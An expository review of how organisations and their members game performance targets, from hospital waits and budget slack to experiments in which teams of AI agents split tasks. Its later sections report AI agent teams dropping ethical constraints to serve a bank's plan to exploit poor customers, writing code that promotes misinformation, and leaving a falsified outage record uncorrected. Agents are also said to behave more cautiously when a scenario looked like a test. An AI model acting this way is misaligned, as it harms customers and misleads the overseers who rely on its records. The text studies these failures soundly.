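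By 2005 the odds of dying in hospital or needing prolonged care had risen 1.5 times at the hospitals that made this trade, relative to those that didn't. But the hospitals weren't split at random. A hospital with too few beds or badly organised theatres would be more likely to make the trade, and might have worse results for the same reasons. The two studies may be compatible, because the national average can improve while patients at some hospitals do worse.

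Outright falsification probably explains little of the overall fall in waits. Auditors who made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 but deliberate misreporting at only three. The checks were limited, and nobody audited the figures systematically. Still, on the fairest reading, the targets achieved a large part of their purpose, but some hospitals met them in ways that left patients whom the targets didn't protect worse off.

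### Job-training centres that timed their reports

The American Job Training Partnership Act funded job training centres and offered them awards for good results. Centres had some choice over when they reported a trainee's result, so they could improve their scores without helping anyone. Suppose a centre wins an award in any year when at least 60 per cent of the trainees it reports have jobs. In the first year 55 out of 100 do, and in the second 70 out of 100. If the centre reports everyone promptly, it wins one award. If it holds back ten jobless trainees until the second year, its rates become 55 out of 90 (61 per cent) and 70 out of 110 (64 per cent), and it wins both.

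Rearranging the dates does not change the trainees' prospects, so it could be only an accounting trick. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), Courty and Marschke tested whether it also took staff time and other resources away from training. They found that the gaming had a negative effect on the programme's true goal, a loss to the whole that the dates alone could not have shown.

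*The Performance of Performance Standards* found that the short-run results used to judge centres were only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to the programme's long-run effects. Even a centre that reported honestly could therefore win awards for work that did little lasting good. Critics had worried more about "cream skimming", in which centres choose applicants who will make their figures look good. The same study found that centres did respond to the standards, but that the efficiency gains or losses from cream skimming were small. Choosing applicants who would find work anyway wastes places, but choosing those who can benefit most may make sense, and the two groups can overlap.

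### Spending before the budget expires

American federal agencies usually lose money they haven't spent by the end of the financial year. Liebman and Mahoney (2017) found in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* that agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the year as in an average week, or nearly 9 per cent of the year's spending. The data covered almost all federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion (*Expiring Budgets and Spending Sprees*, Chicago Policy Review).

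A spike in spending can have causes other than waste. An agency that doesn't know what it will need has good reason to keep a reserve for most of the year, and if no emergency arises, it may have useful projects to spend the reserve on. Congress also contributes to the delay, since departments tend to spend late when their money arrives late. From 2000 to 2009, Congress never finished all the spending bills before the fiscal year began.

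Liebman and Mahoney therefore looked at what the agencies bought, using quality ratings for $130 billion of information technology projects. Projects from the end of the year were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to score below the central value. This is much stronger evidence of waste than the spike in spending. But the ratings don't show exactly how much money was wasted, and rushing a contract may harm computer systems more than office furniture.

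One agency that could carry unspent technology money into the next year had neither the year-end spike nor the fall in quality in this category of spending. This result fits the explanation well, though a single agency may differ from the others in many ways. Using a model fitted to the data, Liebman and Mahoney estimated that allowing agencies to carry money over would raise the benefit from their spending by up to 13 per cent. The rule would have to protect the savings, because an agency that expects a smaller budget next year, as in Kerr's example, will still want to spend what it has.

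### Sales bonuses and growth figures

Companies have year-end rushes too. Larkin (2014) studied software salespeople who timed their deals to suit their bonuses. The company loses little if a customer signs in March instead of April at the same price. But suppose a salesperson takes 10 per cent off a $500,000 price to get the deal signed in March, in time to earn a $20,000 bonus. The company gives up $50,000 and pays the bonus as well. A researcher could detect the bunching by counting deals by month, but would need the prices to measure the cost of the discounts. The researcher would also have to check that customers who sign at the end of a period don't get lower prices for some other reason, such as the size of their orders.

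Chen and colleagues (2019) examined the growth figures reported by Chinese local governments. Local officials who are judged by economic growth and also supply the figures may exaggerate them, but an independent record such as tax receipts can serve as a check. The check becomes more sensitive over time because the exaggerations accumulate. If a province grows by 6 per cent a year but reports 7, its reported output will be about 10 per cent too high after ten years. The resulting gap between reported output and tax receipts should be easier to see than the exaggeration in a single year's growth rate. Tax receipts can also diverge from output for other reasons, such as changes in tax rates or better collection, so a researcher has to rule these out first.

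Such a gap would show that officials had manipulated a figure, but it would not measure the harm to the economy. A false growth figure does harm only when officials waste money on projects to support it, or when the central government trusts it and sends help to the wrong province.

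## Laboratory experiments with people

Experimenters have a better chance of telling a lie from a mistake than someone checking official figures, because they know the true figure and decide what each participant knows and is paid for. Tax receipts, for example, may suggest that a province has exaggerated its growth, but they can't show whether its officials did so deliberately. Experiments therefore help to separate two explanations of why organisations go wrong: the limits of people's reasoning and the conflicts between their interests. Gibbons associates the first mainly with Simon and the second mainly with March.

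### Estimates that suit the estimator

Richard Cyert, James March and William Starbuck suspected that people who estimate costs or sales behave as if a mistake in one direction would hurt them more than a mistake in the other. A cost analyst who estimates too low has to explain an overspend, whereas costs that come in below the estimate are welcome. A sales analyst worries more about estimating too high.

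In the first experiment reported in *Two Experiments on Bias and Conflict in Organizational Estimation* (1961), participants acted as either a cost analyst or a market analyst and had to submit a single estimate based on two assistants' figures. By the usual account, they leaned towards the higher figure when they thought the figures were costs and towards the lower one when they thought they were sales. Nobody had offered to pay them for caution, so they seem to have inferred from the role itself which mistake to avoid.

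Two cautious estimates can distort a profit forecast more together than either does alone. Suppose a product sells for $100, costs $60 to make and will sell 1,000 units, for a profit of $40,000. If the cost analyst estimates $66 and the sales analyst estimates 900 units, the forecast profit is $30,600. Each estimate is off by 10 per cent, but together they understate the profit by nearly a quarter, and the company might turn down a good product.

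The second experiment compared biased and unbiased payments, which matters because departments often have opposed interests. A sales department that wants the product approved may overstate demand while the factory overstates costs. If both exaggerate by 10 per cent in the example, the forecast is $37,400, fairly close to the truth. But the sales department would have to exaggerate by about 18 per cent to cancel the factory's bias. If the product cost $90 to make, the factory's 10 per cent exaggeration would remove nine-tenths of the forecast profit, and the sales department would have to claim ten times the real demand to restore it. A company therefore can't rely on the same two departments' biases to cancel out from one product to the next.

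### Do recipients correct for bias?

Someone who knows that a department exaggerates can discount its figures. The economist Eric Rasmusen cites a survey of firms in which 80 per cent of respondents thought revenue forecasts were overstated and 59 per cent agreed that decision-makers adjust for optimism. If both percentages refer to the same people, at least 21 per cent saw exaggeration but didn't agree that anyone corrected it. The survey collected only opinions, so it doesn't show whether the corrections were too large or too small.

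Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang measured recipients' behaviour more directly in a 2006 experiment. A sender learned a number and sent a message about it to a receiver, who then chose a number in response. The receiver did best by matching the sender's number, while the sender usually did better if the receiver chose a somewhat higher one. Theory predicts that when their interests differ enough, the messages will carry no information and the receiver will ignore them. Senders revealed more of the truth, and receivers trusted them more, than the theory predicted.

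This is encouraging for organisations that depend on honest reports, but it also means a sub-unit willing to exaggerate can exploit recipients who expect most people to be fairly truthful. In another experiment, managers in a simulated company with several divisions communicated their divisions' needs almost as well as theory allowed, but participants then used what they had learned less well than the theory predicted.

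### What executives notice in the same case

DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon (1958) asked 23 executives from one large manufacturing company to read a long business case about a steel firm and write down the most important problem facing its new president. The executives were on a training course, had been told to think about the firm as a whole, and had no apparent reason to mislead anyone.

Five of the six sales executives named a sales problem, compared with five of the other 17. If department made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time. Four of the five production executives named a problem with the firm's organisation, compared with four of the other 18. Three of the four accountants also named a sales problem, but their jobs regularly exposed them to sales questions because they analysed product profitability.

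Dearborn and Simon took this as support for March and Simon's idea that people come to see the whole organisation through their department's sub-goal. But they couldn't assign people to departments. People who already think in terms of customers may choose sales careers, in which case moving them to production wouldn't change what they notice.

James Walsh (1988) re-examined the question with a different group of managers and found much less evidence of narrow perception. Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997), in *The Selective Perception of Managers Revisited*, replicated both studies and concluded that the studies' procedures explained much of the disagreement between them. Managers perceived a wider range of problems when researchers encouraged them to identify more. Walsh and others had thought that experience shapes a manager's general beliefs about business, which then determine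 what the manager notices, but the replication found no sign of this link. Most of the relationships between experience and perception were negative, so experience in an area may lead managers to overlook some problems more than it helps them notice others.

The two procedures resemble different situations at work. A sales director who has an afternoon to list everything wrong with a company can probably think of problems in the factory, but may still put sales first when a board meeting has time for only one problem. A chief executive who wants a broader view might ask each department for five problems instead of one.

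Executives may also notice more outside the classroom. Waller, Huber and Glick (1995), in *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception*, did a field study of top executives and found that their functional experience had no effect on which changes they perceived in their organisations' environments. Competitors and customers may force executives of any background to notice some changes. Together, these studies suggest that departmental experience affects which problem people put first, but they don't support the stronger claim that specialists can't see other problems.

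### The beer distribution game

The beer distribution game, a teaching exercise from MIT, shows how badly a group can do even when its members want the same thing. Four players run a supply chain made up of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. In the version that John Sterman used for *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), each player does the following every week:

1. Receive any cases of beer that have arrived from the supplier.
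2. Fill the customer's latest order and any unfilled earlier ones, as far as stock allows.
3. Record a cost of $0.50 for each case left in stock and $1 for each case still owed.
4. Order more from the supplier or, at the factory, start brewing more.

Cases arrive at least four weeks after a player orders them, or three weeks for the factory, and later if the supplier has run out. The players are not allowed to talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what consumers buy. Consumers want four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

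Each player bet a dollar, and the team with the lowest total cost won the pot. A player therefore gained nothing by saving money at a teammate's expense. Sterman had records from 48 games but kept only the 11, with 44 players, that were free of serious recording errors. This selection probably favoured teams that understood the game. The average results were still poor:

| Player | Highest weekly order (cases) | Cost | Benchmark cost |
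|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 15 | $383 | $46 |
| Wholesaler | 19 | $635 | $50 |
| Distributor | 27 | $630 | $54 |
| Factory | 32 | $380 | $54 |
| Team | | $2,028 | $204 |

Consumers' weekly orders rose by four cases, but by the time the change reached the factory, it had grown to 28. The factory's output peaked around week 20, long after consumers' demand had settled. Orders then collapsed as the surplus beer arrived.

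The teams' costs were about ten times the benchmark, which Sterman calculated by simulating a simple ordering rule with the settings that produced the lowest cost. The rule used only information available to the players, so they could have done far better without knowing what consumers would buy.

The players' main mistake was to pay too little attention to beer they had ordered but not yet received. Suppose a player who ignores those orders is 12 cases short and orders 12 extra. Nothing has arrived by the next week, so the player orders another 12. After four weeks the player has ordered 48 extra cases to fill a gap of 12. Sterman estimated from the players' decisions that they took account of only about a third of the goods on order. A player who counted a third and tried to close the remaining gap every week would order 12, 8, 5 and 4 extra cases over the same four weeks. That makes 29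 in all, more than twice what the player needs.

Each player's excess orders also mislead the next player up the chain. The wholesaler cannot tell that most of a jump in the retailer's orders is temporary. When Sterman asked players afterwards to sketch consumer demand, most drew sharp rises and falls, blaming consumers for a cycle the team had created.

The wholesaler and the distributor together incurred 62 per cent of the cost. A head office that judged each player by this local measure would probably have criticised them first, although the swings began with the retailer. It might also have suspected them of hoarding and introduced a bonus for low stocks. The bonus would have given them a reason to let their customers run short, without correcting the players' failure to count the goods on order.

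Later experiments separated the effects of missing information from those of poor reasoning. When Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue (2006) told players the range of possible consumer demand, orders still became more variable further up the chain. Letting everyone see the stocks at each stage reduced the swings but didn't eliminate them. In a 2014 study with Elena Katok and Sterman, Croson and Donohue kept demand constant and all the players knew this, but many teams still produced swings. The researchers suggested that players held extra stock because they didn't trust their teammates to order sensibly, and that ordering this extra stock helped cause the instability they feared.

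The game is therefore a poor example of goal displacement in the strict sense, because nobody replaced the team's goal with another one. But it is a useful warning against identifying goal displacement from results alone, because well-intentioned people who each see one part of a system can produce shortages, surpluses and inflated orders that look very much like the results of selfish behaviour.

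### Padding a target for pay

Experiments on budgets reintroduce the conflict of interest, because the subordinate helps to set a target and earns more if it is easy to beat. Accountants use the term "slack" for the difference between what the subordinate could achieve and what the budget requires.

Chee Chow, Jean Cooper and William Waller (1988) had participants do a simple production task and set their own targets for it. Participants worked either under an ordinary scheme, which paid them for beating the target, or under a truth-inducing scheme like the Soviet one of 1971. In some cases the superior also knew what the participant could do, and in others only the participant knew. The truth-inducing scheme reduced slack when only the participant knew, but the choice of scheme made little difference when the superior knew too.

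This is roughly what the theory predicts. It suggests that a superior who can judge a reasonable target after watching a few hours of work has little need for a complicated formula, and that such a scheme is more useful for specialised work the superior can't judge.

Even then, it may not work for people who dislike risk. In another experiment published in 1988, Waller found that a truth-inducing scheme reduced slack among participants who were neutral about risk, but not among those who were averse to it. The Soviet rates from the earlier example show why. Suppose the planner proposes a target of 80, and a factory manager thinks output is equally likely to be 80 or 120:

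| Declared target | Pay if output is 80 | Pay if output is 120 | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 100 | −4 | 12 | 4 |
| 120 | −8 | 16 | 4 |

All three declarations pay the same on average, but declaring 80 removes any chance of a loss. A cautious manager will choose it, so the planner will learn very little about what the factory can do. The planner could protect managers from losses by making the penalty smaller, but that would also encourage them to declare too much.

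Some people also pad their budget requests less than they could, even when only their conscience stops them. John Evans and colleagues (2001) asked participants to act as managers who knew the true cost of production and requested money from headquarters to cover it. They could keep any excess, and headquarters could not check the true cost. Many still gave up some of the available money to report honestly or exaggerate less. A company that assumes everyone lies as much as possible may therefore spend more on controls than the lying would have cost.

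### Falling just short of a goal

Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma (2004) examined whether a goal alone can encourage people to lie about their results. Participants made words from sets of letters over several rounds and marked their own work. Some were told to do their best. Others had a goal of nine words per round, and some of these also earned money each time they reached it. The participants believed their answers were anonymous, but the researchers could later match each person's claims with the words on the page.

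People who missed a specific goal were more likely to overstate their results than people who were trying to do their best. This was true even when reaching the goal earned them nothing, so money can't fully explain it. People may still be tempted to misreport a number that a manager describes as only an aspiration. Ridgway made a similar argument about measures that are supposedly only for information.

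Overstatement was especially common among people who fell just short. Someone with eight words had to invent only one to reach the target of nine, which is easier to excuse as a borderline case than inventing six. This is one possible explanation for the bunching in hospital and ambulance records. Unlike in those records, the researchers could check every word here and tell honest successes from false ones.

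Someone doing their best without a specific goal has no threshold to claim they reached, so they have less reason to invent a word. But an organisation that abandoned all its thresholds might get less work as well as fewer false reports, since clear and difficult goals often motivate people. A manager who wants to keep the goal could check a sample of the results just above it, where a small lie is most useful.

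### Careers, loyalty and next year's plan

Most of these experiments lasted a few hours at most and involved small sums. A director who could lose a job over a missed target has a much stronger reason to cheat than a student who could lose a few dollars, but also risks far more if caught. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger. People also advance in their careers by gaining a reputation for always meeting the plan or never embarrassing a superior, and a one-off payment does not reproduce that incentive.

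Loyalty could change the results in either direction. Strangers in a laboratory have no favours to repay and no colleagues to protect, so they may be readier to report the truth about one another. The Army captain who falsified an injury report thought he was protecting his platoon, a motive that a participant working alone would not have. On the other hand, people who have worked together for years may warn each other about problems that the rules of the beer game forbid them to discuss. A real wholesaler can phone the retailer to ask why orders have doubled.

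Repetition matters most for shared plans. A department has reason to hide capacity to avoid a higher target only if another target will follow, and the recipient of its forecasts can learn how much to discount them only by comparing several with what happened. Experimenters can run many rounds, as Charness and colleagues did when they tested the ratchet effect. But participants know that the game will end that day, whereas a department head may negotiate with the same finance director for ten years, and each will remember what the other did last time.

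## Experiments in which AI agents divide one task

Unlike colleagues with a shared history, AI agents can start afresh in every run of an experiment. The experimenter can also give the whole task to one agent using the same language model, a comparison that Selznick and Blau could not make. If the team behaves worse than the single agent, the division of work is the most likely cause.

In most of the experiments in this section, no agent has its own numerical target, so any goal displacement must come from how the agents share the work.

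### A consultancy and a software team

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to teams of agents and to single agents. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they mainly tested. In each task, a business aim conflicted with the rules of conduct that Anthropic publishes as a "constitution" and trains Claude to follow.

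Ten of the tasks went to a simulated consultancy, in which managers, specialists and interns emailed each other and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The researchers based each client's request on a large enforcement action by a different US federal agency. In one task, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25 per cent in 18 months. Its data showed that some poorer and minority customers, who often refinanced or paid late fees, brought in 3.2 times as much revenue per dollar lent as other customers. The single agent received the same request and a list of the consultancy's roles, with instructions to simulate a discussion among them before writing.

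The other two tasks went to a software team, in which a project manager split the work among programmers who approved each other's code. One program had to recommend the 50 news articles that would attract the most views from a collection. The researchers had given the false stories in that collection more views on average. The other program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers scored both programs by running them on new data.

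Proposals are harder to score than programs. Seven language models from different companies rated each proposal from 1 to 7 on business value, using criteria from consulting competitions, and on ethics, using criteria adapted from Claude's constitution. The business criteria included whether the proposal kept to the client's problem instead of switching to a more ethical one. An agent that steered the client away from a harmful plan would therefore lose business points and gain ethics points for the same decision, so the scoring itself creates some of the conflict between the two results.

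### Higher business scores and lower adherence

When the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.1, teams on average scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents in both settings. In the consultancy, the ethics gap was 2.92 points on the seven-point scale.

The responses to the bank's request show a typical difference between a single agent and a team. The single agent refused to target vulnerable customers and instead proposed clearer loan terms and financial education. The team proposed looking for customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000, designing loans around 18-month refinancing cycles, and preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators. The single agent scored 2 for business and 7 for ethics, while the team scored 5.5 and 2.5.

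Single agents refused more often, and refusals received almost perfect ethics scores, so refusals alone might have explained the gap. Shen and colleagues checked this by removing every refusal and comparing the remaining proposals. The gap fell from 2.92 points to 2.27, so refusals accounted for about 22 per cent of it. Even when single agents did what the client asked, they proposed less harmful ways of doing it.

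The graders might also have rewarded cautious wording. To test this, the researchers asked people recruited online to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. They told the raters to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, however politely it was written. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the language models gave them 0.85 and 0.42. The human and model ratings were moderately correlated, at 0.57.

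This makes it unlikely that the gap is just an error by the AI graders, but the human check is too limited to measure its size precisely. Only one person rated each proposal, so nobody knows how closely two raters would have agreed. And the raters were members of the public with no special training in ethics or law.

### How the teams lost a constraint

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and identified two mechanisms. In the first, a manager splits up a task, and the instructions for each part tend to leave out rules that apply to the whole. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those that searched the web or made financial projections did their part without raising any. This resembles March and Simon's identification with sub-goals, although these agents had no long experience of working in a department.

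The effect was visible in the code agents wrote for the news task. Single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, in 30 of 50 runs, whereas teams relied on a language model alone in 37 of 50. In one team, an agent wrote in the documentation that the system would minimise misinformation, but another agent wrote ranking code that gave priority to articles with high misinformation scores. False stories made up 88 per cent of that team's recommendations, compared with 20 per cent for a single agent. Both exceeded the brief's limit of 5 per cent. The team's error may have been a simple misunderstanding, since putting the most suspicious articles first would make sense in a list for fact-checkers.

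In the second mechanism, an agent notices the problem but the team carries on. Agents in the consultancy ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the agents that had sent them. Other agents accepted a harmful idea but added a caveat, which is how the bank's plan came to include documents for regulators. In the software team, one programmer asked another to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation. The second programmer had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the request without pointing out the conflict.

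Both mechanisms are plausible, but reading transcripts can't show how much of the gap each one causes. A direct test would copy the ethical rules into every sub-task, or require the communication director to answer every objection, and then measure the gap again. The researchers did vary the consultancy's structure, across 90 randomly chosen organisations of 3 to 16 agents, and found that structure made little difference.

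Some of the teams' business advantage may have a more innocent cause, since a team could find a cheaper policy partly by searching more widely. In the sepsis task, teams tried a wider range of methods than single agents, which mostly used the simplest one. Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulations also suggested that dividing up goals can help an organisation search.

### Results with other models

The researchers repeated the tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. The table gives the team's average score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1:

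| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the ethics gap nearly closed, and the business advantage also shrank to almost nothing. In the news task, single agents and teams became more careful by about the same amount, so the gap stayed the same. Better training of the individual model can evidently produce a better-behaved team, but it didn't always do so. Even in the consultancy task, a few Opus 4.5 teams wrote proposals with very low ethics scores.

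Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps similar to those of Opus 4.1, but OpenAI's GPT models did not. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team. Teams using GPT-5-mini often failed to format their emails correctly, and single agents frequently did better on business. When the researchers graded the GPT models against OpenAI's published rules, they found gaps in only some scenarios, including one of 1.4 points for the bank. They don't know whether OpenAI trained these models on those rules. A team can fall below the single agent's standard only if that standard is fairly high to begin with.

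### What the teams displaced

The teams served the client's stated goal better than the single agents did, giving the bank a more detailed plan for raising its profits. Kerr's insurance company, by contrast, wanted accurate payments and got overpayments. The teams neglected a constraint on how to pursue the bank's goal, which put its customers at risk.

Whether this counts as goal displacement depends on whose goal one uses. The consultancy did well by the client's standard but badly by Anthropic's, because Anthropic wants Claude to follow its constitution in a team as well as alone. The news task is a clearer case because the client's own brief included the limit on misinformation.

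When an organisation divides its work, constraints are probably easier to lose than objectives. A manager can split a profit target into marketing, product design and cost-cutting, and assign someone to each. A rule against exploiting poor customers applies to all three, but it isn't anyone's main task.

### A false record at a service company

Krishnan's May 2026 post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, describes a different failure, in which a team's official records became false. He simulated a service company with five agents, responsible for operations, finance, customer relations, engineering, and risk and compliance. An important medical customer had suffered an outage. A clock tracked how long the outage lasted, and once it passed a certain point the company was supposed to open a review and consider crediting the customer.

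The cause disappeared from the record in stages:

1. The finance agent wrote about "release timing" without mentioning the decision to hold back an approval.
2. The engineering agent read this and described the sequence of the release, leaving out the hold altogether.
3. The operations agent read the engineering note and changed the work order to "monitoring".
4. In the fifth round, all five agents received decisive evidence of what had happened. They wrote five more reports but did not correct the record.

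The clock in the billing system ended up stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough to trigger the review. An auditor checking that system would have seen the wrong answer. This resembles March and Simon's uncertainty absorption, except that the agents eventually got the evidence and still kept the conclusion.

Krishnan ran the same scenario with a single agent, and it kept the record accurate. Pressure from the company's leaders made no apparent difference to the team. He suspects that the agents stuck too closely to their job descriptions and to the account they had already given, and suggests making one agent responsible for the official record.

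He also lists several set-ups in which the effect did not appear. The agents were cautious when the scenario looked like a test of whether they would lie. They also behaved well when serious evidence was visible early, or when they were instructed to read carefully and revise outdated explanations. A shared document that every agent could read made the task too easy, because the team then acted like a group editing a single note.

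These failures suggest that separate information was an important part of the problem, but they also mean that Krishnan kept changing the scenario until the team went wrong. He reports several successes but not how many runs he tried or how often the record became false. His post shows that this can happen, but it gives no basis for estimating how often it would happen in a real company.

### Managers and self-chosen roles

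An obvious remedy is to give a manager the authority to reject bad work. Human organisations are an uncertain guide to whether this will help with AI agents. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, note that a firm motivates its staff partly through contracts, whereas designers specify an AI agent's rewards, and that agents don't always keep to their roles over a long exchange.

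*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) compared two teams of agents that used the same models, roles and data to write a business report on each of 43 laptops. In one team the manager could send work back for revision up to twice, and in the other it could only comment.

Five language models rated the usefulness of the reports on a five-point scale. Reports from teams whose managers could demand changes scored 4.62, and those from the other teams scored 4.72. The teams whose managers had this authority also processed 51.5 per cent more text, which made their reports more expensive. Their first drafts were much like the other teams' reports. Their second drafts typically kept 88 per cent of the text but added more words such as "may" and "could". The writers seem to have met the demand for changes by softening their claims.

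It is less clear that this made the reports worse. Some of the original claims may have been too confident, in which case the hedging improved them. Two people compared 20 pairs of reports and preferred the team without the authority in 21 of 39 choices, which is close to chance. The managers also had few factual errors to catch, because 85 of the 86 reports gave every technical specification correctly. Agachan and colleagues recommend that managers ask for a revision when a specific check fails, not merely because they think the draft could be better. This is sensible advice even if the loss of quality was small.

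In a larger study, *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) compared ways of assigning work across more than 20,000 tasks, with teams of 4 to 256 agents. In the most successful arrangement, agents worked in a fixed order, saw what earlier agents had finished, and chose their own roles or declined to take part. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this scored 0.875 out of 1 for quality, compared with 0.767 when a central coordinator assigned the roles. Teams did worst when all the agents chose their roles at the same moment. In a smaller trial, these teams scored 0.503, compared with 0.724 for those that took turns, because agents often duplicated each other's work.

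These results don't fully support the title's advice to drop hierarchy and roles. The agents that took turns could see finished work, while those under the coordinator worked in parallel from its plan, so the advantage may have come from better information rather than freedom. The effect of freedom also depended on the model. In another comparison, choosing their own roles slightly helped agents using Claude but hurt those using GLM-5, a weaker model, which scored 0.519 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones. Dochkina invented the tasks, used language models as judges, and did not test whether teams with higher scores were also more likely to drop ethical constraints.

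### The beer game with language models

In the beer distribution game, Sterman's players shared a goal but ordered far too much because they neglected beer already on its way. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced all four players with AI agents and compared their costs with those of more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. Older models' costs were about twice the students'. Newer models did better, and the best set-up, which used the small model Qwen-3 4B, cut costs by up to 80 per cent.

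Results varied widely between runs. Over 30 identical games, teams using GPT-5 mini averaged a cost of 3,927, a third less than the students, but their worst game cost 8,644. Judging by the reported savings, that was more than the average student team spent. The variation grew along the chain, from the retailer, which ordered much the same in every run, to the factory, whose orders differed widely.

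The researchers had each agent make every decision 10 or even 100 times and used the most common answer, but the games remained just as unstable, so random word choice was not the main cause. The model had no reliable rule for managing stock, and asking it repeatedly mostly reproduced the same mistakes. Giving each agent a fixed budget worked better because it prevented panic buying, and it cut costs by 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini. Telling every agent what consumers were currently buying cut costs by about 18 per cent. Adding five weeks of history and analysis helped an older model but made the newer ones do worse than they did with current demand alone.

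In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), Jiang, Hong and colleagues had each agent in a supply chain minimise its own costs, as if head office judged every part of the chain separately. They then replaced one agent with a stronger model. In any position above the retailer, the stronger model reduced its own costs but raised the other agents' costs by more, so the chain's total rose. A head office that looked only at the upgraded agent's results would have wanted more upgrades of the same kind.

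Sharing information about stocks and unfilled orders removed this pattern. Costs were lowest when all four agents used the stronger model and had this information. Jiang and colleagues attribute the losses partly to self-interest, but the agents had been told to cut their own costs, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do without those instructions. The agents also neglected goods on order, much as Sterman's players did, and that mistake can raise the chain's costs without any conflict of interest. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to run the same chain twice with the same models, telling each agent to minimise its own costs in one run and the chain's total costs in the other.

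## AI agents and AI-use targets in working organisations

There is much less evidence from real workplaces than from simulated companies, because real companies seldom run the same business twice with different instructions. Very little of the workplace evidence concerns AI agents with separate roles. More of it concerns people whose employers judge them by how much they use AI or how much they produce with it.

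### A shop with an AI manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that AI agents ran in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase a single agent, Claudius, found products, set prices and dealt with customers. It lost money, partly because it gave discounts and free items too readily. In the second phase Anthropic made another agent, Seymour Cash, Claudius's chief executive. A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts and other merchandise.

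Cash set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back. In one message, Cash set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, ruled out margins below 50 per cent and required its own approval for every financial decision. Cash gave revenue so far as $2,649.20 and the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which understated the gap by $63.55.

After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash turned down more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved nearly nine in ten.

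A refund can cost a shop far more than a discount. Suppose a shop sells items for $20 and gives 100 discounts of $2 and 10 full refunds a month. Cutting the discounts by 80 per cent saves $160 a month, but tripling the refunds costs another $400. Anthropic doesn't give the amounts for its own shop, so outsiders can't tell whether the extra refunds and credits cancelled the savings.

There is no sign that either agent was trying to improve its figures, though this looks like a manager enforcing a rule on margins while money leaves by another route. Anthropic suspects that because the models were trained to be helpful, they made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Both were ready to fix the price of a large onion purchase months in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such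 contracts. Two copies of one model provide little of the benefit that Selznick saw in departments with different views.

The shop's results did improve, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. But Anthropic had also introduced newer models, an inventory system that showed what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. The customers, mostly employees who enjoyed tricking Claudius, had begun to tire of pressing for deals, which would have reduced discounts under any manager. Anthropic thinks the business may have made money despite its chief executive. It gives more credit for the improvement to the merchandise agent's clearly separate role and to a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a customer.

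### A quota of 200 questions a month

The best evidence on gaming an AI-use target comes from a large medical-device company in China. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied about 5,000 of its employees, who got access to an internal AI assistant in March 2025. Only 14.8 per cent tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. It warned employees the first time they missed the target and fined them about 2 per cent of average monthly pay if they missed it repeatedly.

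The quota led people to try the assistant. Another 31.2 per cent of employees first used it in April and 9.1 per cent in May. But among those who used it, 12 per cent submitted exactly 200 queries and 95 per cent no more than 220. Queries also surged towards the end of each month.

Studies of hospital waits usually have to infer what staff did from bunching of this kind, but Gong and colleagues had the text of every query. They found that 31 per cent of queries either repeated one of the same employee's queries from that month word for word or had nothing to do with work. The true share of gaming is probably higher, because an employee could also reword an old question or ask a work question without needing the answer.

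In July the company halved the quota after branches complained that it took too much time. Headquarters announced the change in a memo that some branches treated as an order and others as a guideline. Nineteen branches switched at once, while 15 still enforced the old quota in December. Gong and colleagues used this difference to compare employees under the two quotas in the same month. The lower quota reduced use by 29 queries per employee per month, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90 per cent of the reduction. Useful queries hardly changed, which suggests that the higher quota had not been building good habits.

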